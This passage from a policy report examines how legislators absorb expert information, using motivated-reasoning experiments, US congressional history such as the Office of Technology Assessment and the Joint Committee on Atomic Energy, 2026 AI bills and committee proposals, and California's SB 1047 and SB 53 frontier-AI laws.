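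Some respondents then saw an invented table of parents' satisfaction with two schools. One school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the other had 47 satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The first had more satisfied parents, but the second had the higher satisfaction rate, at 84% against 77%. Other respondents saw a similar table about road maintenance. The researchers asked both groups which supplier performed better, and only one answer was correct.

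When the tables used neutral names ("School A" and "School B"), between 73% and 77% of councillors answered correctly, and their views on privatization made no significant difference. Other councillors saw the same numbers labelled "public" and "private". Among those with the strongest views, an estimated 84–98% answered correctly when the correct answer fit their views, but only 38–61% did when it conflicted with them. This bias was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. Citizens showed it for schools but not for roads, although citizens and councillors did not differ significantly.

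The low end of that range matters because, by Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member's judgment when each member is right less than half the time. If 11 councillors are each right 38% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right only about 20% of the time. Ignorance alone wouldn't push accuracy below 50%, but a strong prior belief can, and councillors from the same party are likely to share that belief.

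In a third experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues asked politicians to compare two providers of physical rehabilitation, using one, three or five rows of figures that all favoured the same provider. The researchers expected more evidence to help, but when the private provider did better, the gap in accuracy between its natural supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. Most of the increase came from the supporters, whose accuracy rose from 77% to 92%, while the opponents' accuracy changed little. The pattern was similar when the public provider did better, but could have been due to chance.

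Some of these councillors may have been reasoning sensibly, giving some weight to what they already knew about public and private schools. Baekgaard and colleagues think this is the less likely explanation, because they had asked the councillors to judge only from the table. The schools were also invented, so the councillors had nothing to lose by answering carelessly, and they might take more care over a real contract.

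One possible remedy is to make people explain their conclusions. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* describes experiments testing this on Danish local politicians and members of the public, using information about schools and care for the elderly. Having to justify an evaluation reduced bias among the public, but the politicians were more resistant. Christensen and Moynihan, who ran the experiments, suspect that the job itself teaches politicians to hold their position, though they had not designed the experiments to test this. They also considered whether people with firmer ideologies are more likely to enter politics, but in that case politically interested citizens should have resisted too, and they improved most.

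Differences in subject and task may help explain why the Danish and Brazilian results differ. Reminder letters were not central to any Brazilian party's identity, whereas Baekgaard and colleagues chose their subject because people cared about it. Brazilian officials read a single headline number, while the Danes had to work out percentages from a table, which gave them more room to reach the conclusion they wanted. Since nobody varied these features one at a time, the comparison can't show how much of the difference each explains.

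### Whether politicians decide better than voters

Legislators make common errors of judgement even when no party dispute is involved. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with people outside politics. The politicians were at least as prone to these errors as the others.

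In a classic psychology task, respondents are told that a disease is expected to kill 600 people and must choose between two programmes. One saves exactly 200 people. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Other respondents face the same choice described in terms of deaths, so that the first programme lets 400 people die. The consequences are identical, so the wording should not affect the choice. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* gives the results for 154 members of parliament.

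| Country | Chose the gamble when the wording stressed lives saved | Chose the gamble when the wording stressed deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 40% | 82% |
| Canada | 34% | 79% |
| Israel | 53% | 68% |

The wording of the same question affected 515 Canadian citizens about as much as it had affected the politicians, or slightly less. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2018) gave a modified version to 440 local politicians across the United States, and the wording again changed their choices.

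Another task tested how 382 legislators responded to sunk costs, meaning money already spent that no decision can recover. They considered whether to extend a government loan programme for small businesses that had not earned back its original investment, according to Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*. The researchers varied the size of the shortfall, which should not matter to a decision about future spending. Politicians were significantly more tempted than ordinary citizens to continue the programme because of the shortfall, according to the University of Toronto's *This fallacy may explain why U.S. Republicans have made some unpopular decisions*. Politicians also favoured whichever option the researchers presented as existing policy more strongly than citizens did.

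These findings weaken the idea that elections select better reasoners. They don't rule out an advantage from better information, because the researchers gave politicians and citizens the same few lines of text and no time to study. Legislators can hold hearings and ask staff to check the figures. But if every member hears a risk described in the same words, the wording can cause correlated errors.

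### Briefings inside a legislature

Members of a legislature mostly take positions on other people's proposals, whereas mayors and councillors run local services. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) tested whether research changes those positions. He randomly assigned members of a US state legislature to receive policy research on pending proposals, so that he could compare them with colleagues who had not received it. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he said he worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a Southern state he did not name. He met with about 75 members.

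The interview's introduction calls this an optimistic account of lawmakers. Legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow when those colleagues change their minds. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), treats such cues as one of three sources of information that help legislators take positions, along with staff briefings and group deliberation.

If members follow informed colleagues, a few of them direct the chamber, as Madison warned. That makes both education and capture cheaper.

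The source of a briefing seems to matter. In four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, legislators responded more to a nonpartisan legislative staffer than to a passionate citizen advocate or professional lobbyists. This suggests that a lobbyist can't change a member's position merely by getting a meeting. But experiments on a few bills can't measure what years of contact or campaign donations might achieve.

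Legislators also respond to information about their voters' opinions. In 2008, researchers surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. A poll can therefore change a delegate's vote on AI even if the delegate learns nothing about the technology. ControlAI's briefings included both polling and technical arguments, so it's unclear which of them persuaded the members who signed.

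### What local officials thought about AI

None of these experiments concerned AI. The closest evidence is from a survey of elected county, municipal and township officials in the United States. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports its results from 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds.

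30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their position, while 52% did not. One likely reason is that 57% thought their local government was unlikely to make any such decisions in the next few years, so they had little incentive to study the subject. The survey did not test what officials knew, so if they were overconfident, the share who were well enough informed would be below 30%.

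Their opinions still changed quickly. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% in a year. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, while the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%.

| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap in percentage points | 32 | 16 |

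The total rise of 18 points is larger than the effect of the Brazilian session, and it happened without anyone briefing the officials. ChatGPT is a plausible cause, but Hatz and colleagues had no comparison group of officials who missed the news, and they acknowledge that other events may have contributed. The change of opinion also does not prove that officials had learned much. They may have reacted to alarming headlines or to trying the product themselves.

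Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits but disagreed more about what government should do. Democrats more strongly supported a wide range of policies, including rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Across both parties, 72% of officials thought such rules would benefit the country. These answers are more than three years old and come from local officials, who may know less about AI than members of Congress with specialist staff.

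### How far AI resembles a reminder letter

The Brazilian mayors had an unusually easy subject. They could send the letters at little cost and on their own authority, several trials had measured their effect, and the policy was not obviously controversial. The session was also associated with well-known universities and took place at a conference run by an organization the mayors trusted.

Some decisions about AI also require little sacrifice, such as signing a statement, requesting a report or supporting a budget for independent testing. Binding rules for developers involve larger sacrifices, and a ban on superintelligence could mean losing medical and scientific advances, as Lord Patel told the House of Lords. A legislator convinced that such a law is necessary must also persuade a majority of colleagues, whereas a mayor could order the letters alone.

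Clear results are the condition that AI policy meets least well. Researchers can test reminder letters by sending them to half the taxpayers in a city and comparing the two halves, but they can't randomly apply an AI law to half a country. They also have no past cases of superintelligence to help them estimate how dangerous it would be. Narrower questions are easier to study, such as whether a safety test catches a known fault or whether a company followed its own procedures. A briefing on those questions can offer something close to the single number that Brazilian officials used. On the larger questions, members get mostly expert opinion and have to decide which experts to trust.

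Party positions on AI looked fairly promising in 2023, when most local officials in both US parties favoured some regulation and the gap between the parties had halved. But agreeing that government should regulate AI does not commit officials to supporting a particular law. If the parties take opposite sides on a specific bill, the Danish experiments suggest that further evidence will mainly help the members who already like its conclusion. People who brief members before then are therefore likely to have more influence than those who brief them later, whether or not the early briefings are accurate.

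## The US Congress and a dedicated AI committee

The US Congress has 535 voting members, but much smaller committees decide which bills reach the full House or Senate. In late 2026 several senators proposed a committee dedicated to AI, whose members would learn the subject on behalf of their colleagues. Congress created a similar committee for atomic energy in 1946 and abolished it after thirty years. It has also tried less drastic ways to learn about technology, including a research office that it later closed.

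### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain technical subjects to its members. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. Its specialists consulted outside experts and groups with a stake in the question, and sent their drafts out for review. The specialists usually described several options and the likely effects of each, and left the choice to Congress. The office published about 750 studies, on subjects including nuclear war, acid rain and lie detectors.

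This design reduced the risk of the selective briefings that Downs described. Neither party could easily order a study to suit itself, and reviewers could notice what a draft left out. But a major study often took more than a year, and critics complained that some arrived too late to be useful. Others said the office duplicated work done elsewhere. Some Republicans also thought it was biased against them, particularly after it questioned President Reagan's plans for missile defence.

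Republicans won both chambers in 1994 on a promise to shrink government, and they began with Congress's own budget. In 1995 they stopped funding the office, which cost a little over $20 million a year. Few voters had heard of it, so closing it carried little political risk. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive the office by funding it again. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland who also wants an AI committee, has called for Congress to do so.

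### The Insight Forums

Congress therefore had no technology office of its own when ChatGPT made AI a political subject. As a substitute, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with one Democratic and two Republican colleagues. In the summer of 2023 they held three briefings for senators, ending with the first classified AI briefing for the whole Senate. In the autumn they held nine AI Insight Forums on subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy, national security and protection against AI's risks.

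The first forum met behind closed doors on 13 September. Schumer said its purpose was to lay a foundation for bipartisan policy that Congress could pass, according to the law firm Mintz (2023). The heads of Google, OpenAI and Nvidia came, along with Elon Musk and Bill Gates. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* notes that the guests also included the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, and Deb Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms. The 21 people at the second forum included Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who is optimistic about AI, and Max Tegmark, who campaigns about its dangers, according to VentureBeat.

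Senators acted as moderators so that their guests could challenge one another. This gave them several partly independent sources instead of a single briefing, though some sessions were more balanced than others. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* described the national security session as perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Its 21 guests came mostly from technology and defence companies, with only two civil society groups and one union represented.

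The guests also had little time to speak. Fortune (2023) counted 165 of them over the nine sessions, or about 18 at each. In a three-hour meeting, each would have had about ten minutes even if no senator had spoken. In ControlAI's British briefings, a lawmaker met with two advisers for 45 minutes. Nobody tested what the senators learned from the forums.

In May 2024 the group published a roadmap of about 30 pages. It proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence. The four senators had decided from the outset to complement the existing committees, so after the forums they encouraged those committees to consider legislation on most other subjects. LAist quotes Schumer saying that Congress "can't and won't solve every challenge AI presents today".

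Congress was slow to act on even one of the roadmap's easier requests. The roadmap asked it to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared access to computing power and data without restricting anyone. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. Its sponsors later reintroduced it, according to Sen. Martin Heinrich's office. In June 2026, two years after the roadmap, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved the House version along with nine other AI bills, which again brought it only to the committee stage.

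In December 2025, House Democrats announced an AI commission limited to their own party, with three co-chairs. It was to meet throughout 2026, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). Its tasks included educating Democratic members and holding regular briefings with industry, academics and civil society groups, according to *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office.

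### The bills of September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that it and its competitors were building systems they would be unable to control. His warning spread widely online. Within days, dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals to regulate AI, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who favours banning superintelligence, invited his colleagues to a private briefing on the risks.

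A policy adviser quoted in the same story said this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. That can't be true of the senators who had heard researchers speak at the forums three years earlier. This time, voters had heard the warning too, just before an election. The timing fits Downs's theory, although AI agents had also hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, responded to the warning by sharing posts that questioned whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said he had made his own decision. Industry groups were spending tens of millions of dollars on the elections.

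*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes three of the main bills, each with sponsors from both parties. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) explains the most restrictive one.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation bill | Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | A federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems |
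| "Kill switch" bill | Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | A way for a person to shut down an AI system |
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Trahan (D) and Obernolte (R) | Broad regulation of AI |
| Catastrophic risk bill, in preparation | Sen. Klobuchar (D), with support from Cruz (R) | Testing by developers and government experts for nuclear and biological threats |
| Superintelligence ban | Sen. Sanders (I) and Rep. Casar (D) | A permanent ban, and a pause on the most advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules |

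The Sanders and Casar bill would also require companies to get federal approval before releasing an advanced system. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" (2026).

None of these five proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 1 December Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the Act.

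Congress had passed a narrower law on one subject covered in the 2024 roadmap. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It does not regulate the development of advanced AI.

Members of both parties had thus heard enough about AI to write bills, but a few leaders controlled whether the bills reached a vote. Educating other members does little for a bill the Speaker will not schedule.

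### Eighteen members for atomic energy

AI bills also have to pass through several committees, because each chamber of Congress sends a bill to the committee responsible for its subject and AI falls under many subjects. The committee's chair largely decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a vote. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), the House Judiciary Committee alone covers copyright, patents and the federal courts, and it has a subcommittee with AI in its name.

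Congress faced a similar problem after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945. Atomic energy was technical, partly secret and important to both the military and industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2004 study *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, Senator Arthur Vandenberg argued that a large committee would scatter responsibility and that the military would be more willing to trust a small one with secrets. Publius had worried that a body could be too small to be safe, but secrecy gave Congress a reason to accept that risk.

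The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the commission. Nine senators and nine representatives sat on the committee, and no party could have more than five of the nine from either chamber. A party that controlled both chambers could therefore hold at most ten of the 18 seats.

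Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to the committee and to no other. The committee could also send bills directly to both chambers for a vote, a power no other permanent joint committee has had in modern times. Usually a House committee and a Senate committee write separate versions of a bill, and a conference of members from both chambers settles the differences. The atomic committee gave both chambers the same text. Between 1958 and 1977 only four of its annual authorization bills needed a conference, and its own members served as the negotiators.

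The committee also had unusual access to secrets. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's work on atomic energy. The committee could also classify its own information and keep other members of Congress from seeing it. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for about eighteen years, but he learned how many atomic weapons the military had and where it kept them only after he joined the atomic committee in 1971.

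The committee employed about 20 staff on average and set their salaries, while a 1946 law limited nearly every other permanent committee to four professional and six clerical employees. The committee could also borrow staff from the agency it oversaw, which gave it more expertise but made it less independent.

The legislative veto let Congress, or one part of it, cancel an action by the executive branch without passing a new law. From 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit certain decisions to the joint committee and wait before carrying them out. For example, it had to wait 30 days while Congress was in session before sharing restricted data with another country. The committee rarely needed to use the veto because officials preferred to reach an agreement with it first.

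Despite these powers, the committee was fairly passive until 1949. It then pressed the agency to expand its programmes and came to act almost as a partner in running them. The Congressional Research Service attributes this partly to the personalities of the committee's members, many of whom were senior and served for years.

### Expertise and promotion

The Congressional Research Service reports that the committee had a reputation as one of the most effective in the history of Congress. Admirers credited it with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals, and most of the progress in civilian nuclear power. In Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, Senate historian Richard Baker said it had the staff and authority it needed. A senior Republican aide told the newspaper that it "wasn't really that effective", but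 he spoke anonymously and was arguing against a new joint committee.

Most of this praise is based on how much nuclear technology the country built. Green and Rosenthal concluded in 1961 that with ordinary committees, the country would have invested much less in atomic energy and had less advanced technology. They were probably right about the committee's influence, but that does not show the extra investment was wise. Expertise in building reactors also did not guarantee good judgement about their safety or waste.

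Green and Rosenthal also thought a shared sense of mission defined the committee more than its unusual structure did. Its members believed in nuclear power and worked to expand it. During its first 14 years, by their count, 15 of its 37 members came from the mountain and Pacific states, which had about 15% of the country's population. New Mexico, Washington and Idaho had major atomic facilities. A member from such a state had good reason to protect its contracts, which fits Madison's description of legislators as parties to the causes they decide.

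The rest of Congress could not easily correct the committee. Few other members knew much about atomic energy, and they could not see the secret information. They received one proposal instead of competing bills. When the 18-member committee was largely united, Congress almost always followed it, even against the president, so convincing most of the committee was usually enough to convince Congress.

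Symington was shocked by how close the committee was to the officials it oversaw. He was particularly disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, whose nuclear ships and submarines cost billions of dollars. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Other critics said it listened only to the nuclear lobby and had failed to control the spread of nuclear technology.

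These accusations came from opponents and don't prove that lobbyists had captured the committee. In 1946 Congress had wanted atomic energy developed, so members who promoted it in the early years were arguably doing what the public had chosen them to do. By the 1970s much of the public was more worried about accidents and waste, and the committee was slow to respond. Its members may have been sincere throughout. But they had learned the subject mostly from people who were building the technology, and Congress relied on what they had learned, so any mistakes they had picked up became correlated errors across Congress.

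### Why Congress abolished it

Critics of nuclear power first attacked the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. In 1974 President Ford signed a law that split these jobs between two new agencies. Some members of the joint committee had also begun to doubt its commitment to nuclear power, and others wanted the committee to cover every kind of energy.

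Rival committees took advantage of this division. The House gave its Interior Committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy in 1974, and in early 1977 its Democratic majority took away the joint committee's power over legislation. Congress formally abolished the joint committee on 5 August 1977. According to a newspaper report that the Congressional Research Service quotes, liberals also wanted to change nuclear policy by slowing development and paying more attention to health, the environment and weapons proliferation.

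The model attracted interest again in 2004, when the 9/11 Commission suggested a similar joint committee to oversee the intelligence agencies. The Senate changed its own committees instead, and the intelligence bills that both chambers passed that October left the idea out.

### The proposals for an AI committee

The 2026 proposals were much less ambitious than the atomic committee. On 9 September, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Senate leaders for a select committee, a type set up for one subject. In *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office, he specified that both parties should share its membership and leadership and that it should have subpoena power, so it could legally compel people to testify or hand over documents. It would investigate and produce "actionable legislative recommendations", while existing committees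 kept control of the bills.

Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made a similar request on 24 September. His proposed committee would hold hearings, bring in technical experts, coordinate the work of other committees and recommend policy. His letter did not specify its size or define its jurisdiction in detail, according to MeriTalk. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) quotes his assurance that the committee would "complement, not displace" other committees. Schumer's group had promised much the same about the forums. But Luján also argued that working groups could not replace a standing institution able to build expertise and produce legislation, so he may have wanted the committee to do more than advise.

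By November the Democrats had won both chambers, and their senators were about to elect a majority leader. John Hickenlooper of Colorado withheld his support from both candidates and asked each for a "day one plan" on AI. According to an Associated Press story on WFTV, he proposed a select committee to consolidate the discussion because he thought Congress had made too little progress since the forums. His priorities included independent evaluation of AI systems, protection of national security and clear rules for holding companies accountable. These are goals for legislation, but they don't establish whether his committee could write it.

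Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, answered Hickenlooper with a more detailed plan on 23 November. He wanted a bipartisan joint committee of House and Senate members to hear from a range of experts and develop legislation, while existing committees oversaw the industry. His plan went further than Gallego's proposal, but the new committee's role in developing bills would not in itself give it the power to send them to a vote. He also wanted the Senate to advance bipartisan AI bills without waiting for the committee.

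The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, supported a joint select committee that November. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* presents the committee as the best way to get Congress to act on automated AI research, in which AI systems develop new ones. The think tank considers the threat from this research urgent enough to justify decisive action. A joint select committee's powers depend on the law or resolution that creates it.

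Congress has occasionally given a temporary committee a great deal of power. In 2011 it created a joint select committee of 12 members, six from each party, to reduce the budget deficit, and guaranteed their plan a vote without amendments or delay. The members could not agree on a plan. An equal split prevents one party from controlling a committee, but it also lets either party block a plan.

### The objections and the leadership vote

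Ted Cruz said a plan to take AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Several Democrats were also cautious. Ron Wyden, who was about to lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Sanders, who expected to lead the health and labour committee, did not endorse the idea. In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against an AI panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

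These chairs had an interest in keeping their power, but their objection has some merit. The Finance Committee knows more about taxes than a new AI committee would, and the intelligence committees know more about foreign spies. A new committee would take months to hire staff and learn what the existing committees already know. Cruz still hoped the parties would agree in the next Congress on how to address catastrophic risk, so he was not arguing against all legislation. But the existing committees had kept responsibility for AI after the 2024 roadmap and had produced no general law on AI safety.

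On 1 December Schumer defeated Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12. The other six Democrats voted for someone else or did not vote, according to Scripps News' *Senate Democrats stick with Schumer despite leadership challenge*. The ballot was secret, and Van Hollen's platform also covered food aid, health insurance and the Senate's rules, as CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* explains. The result therefore does not show whether Senate Democrats support the AI committee.

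Schumer had not said whether he supported a joint committee. His spokeswoman said he was preparing an "ambitious AI agenda" with the incoming committee heads, which suggests that those heads would keep the leading role. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select committee in the House, where Ted Lieu had been privately promoting one. More than two dozen representatives from both parties had already joined a less formal group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

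The House could create its own select committee by a simple majority, and Democrats won at least 259 of its 435 seats. They will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, where opponents can block most legislation unless 60 senators vote to proceed. Schumer promised only that his party would discuss changing this rule, according to The Korea Times' *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats* (2026). Under the present rule, a contested AI bill would need at least four Republican votes in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him, including about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. A committee could help draft a compromise that attracts those votes.

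### What would carry over from the atomic committee

The professional staff would be the easiest feature to copy. Twenty specialists at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, a small amount for Congress. Unlike the guests at a forum, they could work on the subject every day and check what companies told the members. They would be hard to hire and keep, because AI companies can pay much more. Staff who hope to join one of those companies later may also be reluctant to offend it.

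Access to information would be harder to reproduce. The government owned most atomic secrets, and one agency had a legal duty to share them with its overseers in Congress. Private companies hold most of the equivalent knowledge about advanced AI. Gallego's subpoenas would help a committee that already knew which documents to ask for, but they would not keep it informed. To do that, Congress would have to require companies to report to the committee or to a federal body, such as the programme Hawley and Blumenthal proposed. The 1946 law worked partly because it created both the agency and the committee that oversaw it.

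Congress can create a committee by resolution without the president's approval, but a resolution does not bind officials as a law does. The atomic committee's right to information had the force of law. To give an AI committee the same right, Congress would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

A dedicated AI committee could not have a legislative veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions in this way. Congress could still require an agency to announce a decision and wait before acting on it, but to overturn the decision, both chambers would normally have to pass a new law and send it to the president.

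An AI committee is unlikely to get exclusive jurisdiction, and probably should not. Atomic energy was fairly easy to separate from other subjects, while AI already affects medicine, banking, schools and weapons. Exclusive jurisdiction would take work from nearly every committee chair in Congress and remove the rivals who might notice the AI committee's mistakes. Van Hollen's division of labour, in which one committee drafts the law while others question the companies, would keep those rivals and give members more than one source of information, though members may also get conflicting bills.

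Congress would also be less likely to defer to an AI committee. Most members left atomic energy to the specialists because they knew little about it and had no strong interest in it. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in 2026. Members who expect to answer to those voters will want to make up their own minds. The committee would therefore have less power than its atomic predecessor, but lobbyists would also gain less by persuading a few of its members.

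An AI committee should above all avoid copying the atomic committee's sense of mission, but it could easily develop one of its own. Gallego wants his committee to study safeguards while keeping the United States ahead in AI, and the 2024 roadmap also combined promotion with protection. Both aims are legitimate, but the Atomic Energy Commission had similar dual responsibilities, and Congress eventually divided them between two agencies. An AI committee could reduce the danger of becoming too attached to such a mission by hiring some staff solely to look for risks and replacing a few of its members every two years. It would lose some expertise through regular turnover, since the atomic committee's long-serving members knew their subject unusually well.

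## State legislatures writing AI safety law: California and New York

While Congress argued over which committee should handle AI, two state legislatures passed laws on its most severe risks. California's legislature has 120 members and New York's has 213, but in both states the bills depended on one or two members who knew the subject and on a governor who could veto them. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's, and Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored New York's.

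### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), mainly covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

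The bill would also have created the Board of Frontier Models, an appointed body of nine members. The board would have included experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and no member could have a financial interest in a company it regulated. A state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year, subject to the board's approval.

Earlier versions were stricter. The trade site CoinGeek reported that in August 2024 the bill's backers gave in to pressure and dropped criminal penalties for lying about a model, along with a proposed state division for frontier models. They also lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records that the Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

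Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought it could give the public a "false sense of security". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* instead attributes the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying. The center's sister organization had co-sponsored the bill, so it is not a neutral source. But the law Newsom signed a year later also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so his objection to the threshold probably wasn't decisive. He may also have minded the threshold less because the new law's duties were lighter.

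Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The bill had passed the Senate by that margin, but had fallen six votes short of it in the Assembly.

### The governor's experts

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of scholars to propose a framework for regulating frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025. Twenty-three scholars wrote the report independently, not on behalf of their institutions. They included Deb Raji, the auditing expert who had attended the US Senate's first Insight Forum.

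The report emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. It also recommended that third parties assess the developers' risks. The scholars had nine months to prepare the report, which gave legislators a source of advice besides the bill's sponsor and the companies the bill would regulate. It was also useful politically, because Newsom had commissioned it and would find it awkward to veto a bill that followed it.

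Wiener had already started on a second bill, SB 53, and in July he expanded it to include much of the report. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments would require developers to undergo annual third-party assessments, as the working group had recommended, and to disclose whether they could shut down their models. Unlike SB 1047, the bill didn't require them to keep that ability. The amendments also limited the bill to companies with annual revenue above $100 million.

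On 5 September, a week before the legislature adjourned for the year, another set of amendments removed the third-party assessments. The final text also omits the disclosure about shutdown, and its revenue threshold is five times as high. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

### What survived from SB 1047

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The table compares the bill Newsom vetoed with the text of SB 53, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces.

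| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing | Those training a model with over 10²⁶ calculations, with the main duties only for companies above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Company describes its own approach, publishes it and must follow it |
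| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, but large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down the model | No duty |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Large developers must say how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
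| Liability | State can sue for damages as well as penalties | State can sue for penalties only |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| Protected whistleblowers | All employees and some contractors | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |

SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to keep that risk below a certain level. A company can write a weak safety plan, follow it and still comply with SB 53. But large developers can be fined for breaking their own plans or making misleading statements about them. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which the public may never see.

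The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would still have to report incidents, though it wouldn't face the fine for not doing so.

### Who changed the California bill

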